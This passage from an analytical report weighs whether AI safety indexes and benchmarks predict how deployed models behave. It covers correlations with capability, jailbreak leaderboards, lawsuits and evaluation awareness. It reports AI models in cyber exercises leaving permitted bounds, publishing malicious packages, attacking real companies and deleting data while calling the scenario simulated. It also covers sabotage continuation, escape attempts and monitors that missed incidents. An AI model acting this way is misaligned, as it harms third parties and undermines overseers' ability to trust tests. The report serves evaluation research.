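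| Machiavelli | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half the safety tests in the study correlated strongly with capability. Scores on the others were largely unrelated to capability or fell as it rose. More capable models answered questions about right and wrong more accurately, but they also flattered users more and answered questions about weapons more accurately. The charge that safety scores measure capability therefore applies to only some tests.

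A composite safety score can look unrelated to capability even though every test in it depends on capability. This can happen if capability raises a model's score on half of the tests and lowers it on the other half, because the effects may cancel out in the average. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test also report its correlation with capability.

Many of these researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety. The center's later Risk Index was consistent with their findings, since the most capable model ranked only ninth for safety when the index launched.

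Wang and colleagues returned to the question two years later with newer models and agent tests. They measured capability by averaging standardised results on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. The correlation between safety and capability depended partly on which safety statistic they used. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. That correlation had been 0.85 across the first nine models.

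They also compared capability with three results from outside the four agent tests. More capable models did better at ordinary customer-service tasks (0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Resistance to jailbreaks was almost unrelated to capability (0.08). After the team added newer models, the figure for blackmail and leaks moved to −0.16 and the figure for jailbreaks to 0.34. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

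AgentHarm seems to measure something besides capability. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between a model's AgentHarm score and its resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test. The uncertainty range is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. Still, the result is good evidence that capability alone doesn't explain why some models help with harm more readily than others.

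A buyer may not mind if a safety score partly tracks capability. A hospital, for example, benefits when a chatbot makes fewer mistakes, whatever the reason. This matters more to someone who wants to know which developer takes safety seriously, because a high score may reflect a large training budget.

### What a combined score can still do

A composite score can be useful without measuring one thing. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to summarise the condition of a newborn. It adds up marks for five signs, including heart rate and breathing, which don't need to rise and fall together. A safety score could work the same way if its publisher could justify its choice of tests and the weight given to each.

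Many safety rankings also lack a specific purpose like that of the Apgar score, which doctors use to see whether a baby needs help. Yu and colleagues point out that safety tests are normative, meaning that they depend on a judgement about which outcomes are bad. A leaderboard's readers include hospitals, game studios and governments, which care about different harms, so no set of weights can be correct for every reader.

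A buyer can reasonably use a combined score as a first filter. In Wang and colleagues' data, o3-mini and Nova-Lite were in the top six on all three tests, so almost any average would put them on the buyer's shortlist. It would also leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which was in the bottom five on all three. The buyer would still need the separate results to choose among the shortlisted models.

It is unclear how much an average of safety tests reflects the models rather than the tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) estimated how well models would keep their rankings if the tests or the software around the models changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result was 0.25, with a 95% range from 0 to 0.88. The study's five models and four tests were too few to show whether the average was nearly useless or very reliable. Even with 12 tests and twice as many software setups, the estimate would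 rise only to 0.51.

### What a ranking should publish

Readers need uncertainty ranges to know which gaps in a table are meaningful. Suppose one model passes 70% of 400 requests and another passes 67% of a different 400. The margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, twice the gap. The margin would be smaller if both models answered the same 400 requests, as they do on most leaderboards, but the publisher has to calculate it. In AI testing generally, few publishers do this. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

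Running a test more than once also helps, because models don't always give the same answer. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a safety test in Norwegian and ran it ten times on each model. For ordinary models, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100. With nine runs the gap was 0.9 points, though it was bound to shrink because those nine runs made up most of the average. A leaderboard based on a single run of a short test could easily put two models in the wrong order.

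Publishing the results for each test would let readers apply their own weights. With very little extra work, the publisher could also show how the ranking changes under a few reasonable sets of weights. Severe failures need their own column. When Gautam and colleagues compared two models for use by Norwegian public agencies, the safer choice depended on the type of situation and on whether they looked at average scores or severe failures.

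Safety rankings should report over-refusal alongside refusals, but few agent safety benchmarks measure it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classified 40 of these benchmarks and found that 24 measured safety but not usefulness. Only four combined the two or tested directly for over-refusal.

*Scorer checks* are just as important, because results depend so much on the scorer. A publisher should name the judge model and its version, print its instructions and threshold, and rescore a sample of replies with a different judge. It should also test the judge on cases where the answer is known. Gautam and colleagues did this by comparing ordinary models with versions whose refusal behaviour had been removed, and most of their setups separated the two almost perfectly. When they compared small judges with a much stronger one, the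 smallest gave a mild rating or a pass to 44% of the replies that the strong judge had rated as serious failures. Two larger judges did so about 10% of the time.

Publishers of private tests can do most of this without revealing their questions, by releasing ranges, separate results and agreement between judges. They could also stop giving every model its own place and, if the ranges for the fourth to ninth models overlap, list all six as tied for fourth.

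## Whether ranking positions match the behaviour of deployed models

Someone choosing between Claude and Gemini may take Anthropic's C+ and Google's C in the AI Safety Index to mean that Claude is slightly less likely to do harm. To check whether ranking positions support that kind of inference, researchers have to compare them with evidence that wasn't used in the ranking.

Much of the obvious evidence fails this requirement. The Current Harms domain already includes four sets of test results and a record of major incidents, so the index is bound to agree with those sources to some extent. Evidence that appeared after 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting, is better because the reviewers couldn't have seen it.

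The comparison is also difficult because it covers only nine companies. Two unrelated rankings of nine companies have a correlation of 0.70 or stronger, positive or negative, about 5% of the time, so anything weaker is hard to distinguish from chance. Two rankings can fall short of 0.70 even if only one company is out of order. If a second ranking matched the index except that it put xAI first instead of seventh, xAI would differ by six places and the six companies above it by one place each. The squared differences would add up to 42, for a correlation of 0.65.

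### What the index's own test results show

The test results built into the index can still show what kind of safety its ranking reflects. The Future of Life Institute gives reviewers test scores for one leading model from every company except Meta. This table shows how closely the ranking on each test matches the companies' ranking in the July 2026 index. The correlations were calculated for this report from the institute's figures, with safer models ranked higher on every test.

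| Test | Companies | Rank correlation with the index |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming (resisting jailbreaks) | 7 | 0.96 |
| Center for AI Safety's six-test average | 8 | 0.79 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (overconfidence) | 8 | 0.74 |
| TrustLLM | 8 | 0.74 |
| Refusing hazardous virology questions | 8 | 0.71 |
| HELM Safety | 8 | 0.66 |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | 8 | 0.60 |
| HELM AIR-Bench | 8 | 0.59 |
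| Machiavelli (deception in text-based games) | 8 | 0.31 |
| TextQuests (harm in adventure games) | 8 | −0.14 |

The index ranks companies in almost the same order as their resistance to jailbreaks, with only Anthropic and OpenAI swapped. A random ranking of seven companies would match this well about once in 720 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with ten tests in the table. Agent Red Teaming also contributes too little to the index to explain the match. It is one of six tests behind one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it would make up only about 0.3% of a company's score. A likelier explanation is that companies with the staff and money to defend their models also write fuller frameworks and run more tests.

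The two tests at the bottom of the table let a model act within a game. xAI's Grok 4.3 did the least harm in the adventure games, scoring 3.9, while the other seven models scored between 17.2 and 26.2. These tests come closer than the others to showing what a model does when it acts on its own, although games are a crude substitute for real work.

Two oddities in Google's results show how fragile these correlations are. Its HELM Safety average of 0.87 leaves out a score of 0.00 on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. Random guessing would get about a third of those questions right, so the zero probably means that the scoring software couldn't read the model's answers. Including the zero would lower Google's average to 0.70 and the correlation with the index from 0.66 to 0.50. On AIR-Bench, Google's overall score of 0.77 is lower than all four of its category scores, which range from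 0.81 to 0.85, so one of those figures is probably wrong. An overall score within that range would raise the correlation from 0.59 to 0.72.

### Later tests of resistance to attack

FAR.AI's leaderboard provides an outside check on four of the nine companies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) report tests from the week of 13 July in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They counted a jailbreak as universal, meaning reusable, if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They then estimated how much an attacker with their tools would spend to find one.

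| Company and index grade | Model tested | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 automated tries | In 500 expert-guided tries | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (C+) | Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| OpenAI (C) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind (C) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| xAI (F) | Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The order is consistent with the index, although with only four companies and a tie for first, an unrelated ranking would fit this well one time in 12. The gaps between companies are very different, however. OpenAI and Google have the same letter grade in the index and scores only 0.27 points apart, but finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least 50 times as much for OpenAI's model as for Google's. Google scores 1.36 points higher than xAI, but finding one for its model would cost only about five times as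 much as for xAI's. A buyer worried about misuse would do better to group Google with xAI than with OpenAI.

The dollar figures are rough measures of how hard an attack is to find, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that they aren't market prices. The $14,000 is a lower bound, because nobody found a universal jailbreak for either of the two strongest models. Timm and colleagues also estimated the costs in other ways, which changed the amounts but not the order of the models.

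FAR.AI ranks Google ahead of xAI. The Center for AI Safety's jailbreak test gives the same order, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 68.0 and Grok 4.3 at 90.1, where lower is safer. The Center's six-test average reverses it, with Grok at 47.1 and Gemini at 57.7.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues), which covers slightly older models, also found Google and OpenAI close on standard text tests. GPT-5.2 responded safely 91.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 88.1%. In attacks using images as well as text, GPT-5.2 responded safely about 97% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro fell to about 60% on one of the tests. In text-only attacks, no model exceeded 85%, and GPT-5.2's worst-case result was 82%, compared with 12% for ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and 4% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

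Gray Swan's private tests cover newer models. Its November 2026 reports give the chance that a single attack gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, and how often the model cheats on ordinary tasks.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

OpenAI's models do better than Google's in every column, as the companies' index positions would suggest. A small chance of success per attempt adds up over repeated attempts. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried the chemical test 20 times would succeed at least once about 25% of the time against Astra and 69% against Neon.

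A company's position is still little help in choosing among its models. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan dates six days before Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs. The gap between these two Google models is wider than the gap between Neon and Astra.

In Gray Swan's anonymous competition that month, participants broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra on 0.3% of attempts, the lowest rate of the 24 models ranked. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, at 11.4%, but Nvidia isn't in the AI Safety Index. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model at all, so these rates measure what determined attackers can do and are a poor guide to what most users will see.

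### Incidents during cyber tests

Attack tests measure how a model responds to a malicious user. But in a series of incidents that became public in the summer of 2026, models did serious harm while working on legitimate tasks their testers had set.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It disclosed a fourth in September. In each case, Claude was doing an exercise in which a model has to break into a test machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the testing partner's setup had left the connection open. According to Anthropic, the models then entered real organisations' systems:

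- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped once it concluded that they were real.
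- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

Anthropic's test scores in the July index also come from Opus 4.7. The model scored 0.96 out of 1 on HELM Safety and had the best average of the eight models on the Center for AI Safety's tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate case in which its testers had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", which its security team noticed on 28 July. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* attributes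 17 of the 19 instances to Mythos 5.

Other highly ranked companies have had similar incidents. OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. CNN and The Indian Express have reported cases at Meta and Google, and both companies confirmed them.

Refusal tests could not have predicted this, because they check how a model responds to a harmful request, and these testers had asked for a legitimate exercise. The harm came from how the models pursued it over runs of 10 to 34 hours, whereas most refusal tests end after a single reply. Jailbreak tests would probably have missed it too, because nobody was trying to get past the models' safeguards.

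Anthropic says its own checks before release didn't reveal misalignment this severe. It had never run a cyber exercise that contained both signs of being simulated and signs of being real, and that couldn't be solved within the permitted limits. It has since added one.

The incidents show that a company could rank first in the index while its models behaved in ways that the index's tests didn't cover. They don't show that Anthropic deserves to rank lower than its competitors, because nobody has published a comparison of how often each company's models would behave this way under the same conditions.

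### Why incident counts mislead

A simple count of incidents would penalise the companies that look hardest for them. The number of known incidents is roughly

K = N × h × d,

where *N* is how much people use a company's models, *h* is how often that use leads to serious harm, and *d* is the share of harmful cases that become public. A buyer wants to know *h*. If two companies each have ten serious incidents, and one publishes eight while journalists discover one at the other, the more open company will look eight times as dangerous.

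A ranking that deducted points for each disclosed incident would give companies a reason to search less. Anthropic's first review found three incidents and missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If it had stopped in July, its count would be three, and if it had never looked, its count might be zero. A better ranking would grade how thoroughly a company searches and how fully it reports what it finds, separately from the incidents themselves.

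Differences in use and ability also distort incident counts. A product with 100 times as many users will probably have more incidents even if it is safer per conversation. A weak model may never break into a company's systems simply because it lacks the ability.

The record on Grok is easier to interpret because outsiders documented the harm. The Future of Life Institute cites reports that Grok generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one 24-hour period. Researchers estimated that it made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. xAI first blamed users, then announced restrictions on the Grok account on X. Journalists found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

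The text tests did not predict this. Grok 4.3 had the same listed HELM Safety average as Gemini 3.1 Pro and the third-best of eight averages on the Center for AI Safety's tests. Those tests measure a language model's replies and actions, but most of the harm came from an image tool. xAI's F for Current Harms, which also reflects the incidents, matches its products' behaviour better than its test scores do.

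Lawsuits over users' deaths mostly concern companies near the top of the index. The parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide and that OpenAI had removed long-standing safety protocols. A Texas couple allege that ChatGPT told their 19-year-old son a fatal combination of drugs was safe. OpenAI says ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that it has since replaced the version their son used. Google was a defendant in five cases over Character.AI's chatbots that ended in settlements in 2026. It faces another lawsuit over a 36-year-old man's relationship with Gemini.

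These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits partly reflects how many people use ChatGPT and Gemini. The only incident the institute lists for Mistral, which ranks last, is a theft of the company's own code and data. A buyer can learn very little from this about whether Mistral's chatbot is safe for a teenager.

The lawsuits also concern harm that most refusal tests don't measure. Google says Gemini identified itself to the man as an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. A model could pass a test for such referrals and still encourage a damaging relationship over weeks of conversation. OpenAI has told the institute that, since GPT-5.3, it has run "dynamic" mental health evaluations before release, which may better reflect how people use a chatbot.

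### How the tested version differs from the product

The Claude models in the four incidents ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5's filters on transcripts of the first three incidents, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each and would have blocked all three. A customer using Fable 5 would therefore have been unlikely to see this behaviour, even if the underlying model had the same tendencies.

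Other safeguards would have been less reliable. Auto mode, a feature of the programming tool Claude Code that blocks dangerous actions, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. One monitor that Anthropic uses to review transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated, and about 50% when it could not.

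A deployed model can also be less safe than the version that was ranked. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral let anyone download their leading models, without protection against people removing the safety training. A rank based on the original version applies only to customers who don't modify it. Someone who removes the refusals will have a much more dangerous model.

Developers also replace their models faster than some rankers publish. The July index used test scores for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. That same month, FAR.AI tested newer models from three of those four companies. By November, Gray Swan had reports on three new Google models dated within nine days of one another.

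An update doesn't always make a model safer. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 with expert guidance, and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, including cyberattacks, the newer model did about the same or worse. Anthropic and OpenAI were more consistent. Their earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had also resisted every universal jailbreak FAR.AI tried.

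Small product changes can also make a ranking inaccurate. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it made the model too flattering. A ranking made just before that update would have misdescribed the model people were using a week later. Rankers can reduce this problem by publishing the exact version and test date beside each score, and by retesting when a developer changes the model or its filters.

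### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness can make a model's measured failure rate misleading. If *a* is the share of tests that a model recognises as tests, the failure rate that a tester sees is

F = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₂,

where *f*₁ is its failure rate when it recognises a test and *f*₂ is its rate when it doesn't. Suppose Model A notices 80% of tests and never fails those, but fails 10% of the time otherwise. Its measured failure rate is 2%. Model B fails 5% of the time whether or not it notices. A ranks higher, although people who use it will see twice as many failures.

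Anthropic's experiments suggest that models can behave worse when they know someone is testing them, whereas this example assumes that they behave better. The company built a simulated version of the incidents, in which models could finish the exercise only by leaving the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake.

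The models were right that the scenario was simulated, which makes the result hard to interpret, because a model that harms only imaginary people may be safe with real ones. But Mythos 5 had given the same justification during the real incident, so a test that didn't count harmful acts whenever a model called them simulated would have missed that incident too. When Anthropic replayed parts of that transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

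Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two explanations are improved training and awareness of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation, since adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a test that the models hadn't trained on. But it acknowledges that the models may have recognised the simulation, for instance because a language model wrote the messages that supposedly came from humans.

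The same problem affects tests of sabotage. In another test, AISI put models into the middle of an attempt to sabotage AI research and checked whether they would continue. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution with these results because models are getting better at recognising evaluations. Opus 4.7's result is encouraging, but the same model attacked a real company in one of Anthropic's four incidents. It had correctly identified the company as real and assumed, without checking, that the exercise allowed the attack.

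Anthropic's models rank differently even across two of its own simulations. One was the hacking exercise, and the other measured how often models tried to escape a restricted computing environment. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape, but it ranked sixth safest of eight in the hacking exercise. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the two results is zero. Anthropic doubts that these tests rank its models precisely. A company's rank is an even weaker guide to how one of its models will behave in a particular job.

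### How to test rankings against real use

A direct test would compare safety ranks with how often the ranked products cause harm in ordinary use. It could record several rankings on one date, then sample conversations from the following month, before the models changed much. Yu and colleagues argue more generally that safety tests need better probability estimates and a clearer connection to the real world.

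Raters who didn't know which company made each product would look for serious failures, such as usable instructions for violence or encouragement of self-harm. The researchers would also have to allow for differences between users. A programming assistant gets few messages from people in crisis, so its raw failure rate may be low even if it handles them badly. The fair comparison is a standardised rate,

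R = Σ wₖpₖ,

where *p*ₖ is how often a product fails on requests of type *k*, and *w*ₖ is that type's share of requests across all products. Every product would then face the same mix of requests on paper.

The samples would need to be large. If one product fails in one conversation out of 10,000 and another in two, a study needs about

7.84 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

conversations per product to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. For nine products, that is more than two million. Language models could do a first pass, as Anthropic's did when it searched its transcripts, but people would need to check a sample of the conversations that the models passed as well as those they flagged.

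Comparing models instead of companies would also help. With 30 models, a correlation of about 0.36 is enough to be distinguishable from chance, half the correlation needed with nine companies. However, 30 models from five developers would provide less evidence than 30 unrelated models.

Researchers without access to companies' logs could ask volunteers to donate their conversations, but people with the most sensitive ones would be the least likely to agree. Researchers could also open ordinary accounts and hold long, scripted conversations in the actual apps. This would test each model with the product's filters and instructions in place, although the model might still detect that the conversation was scripted.

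Agents need a different measure, perhaps how often a model exceeds its user's authorisation per 1,000 hours of work. Only developers and their business customers have most of the records needed to calculate this. Anthropic has agreed to let the evaluator METR examine transcripts and question staff about its four incidents. A study of rankings would need similar access at several companies, including some with low ranks.
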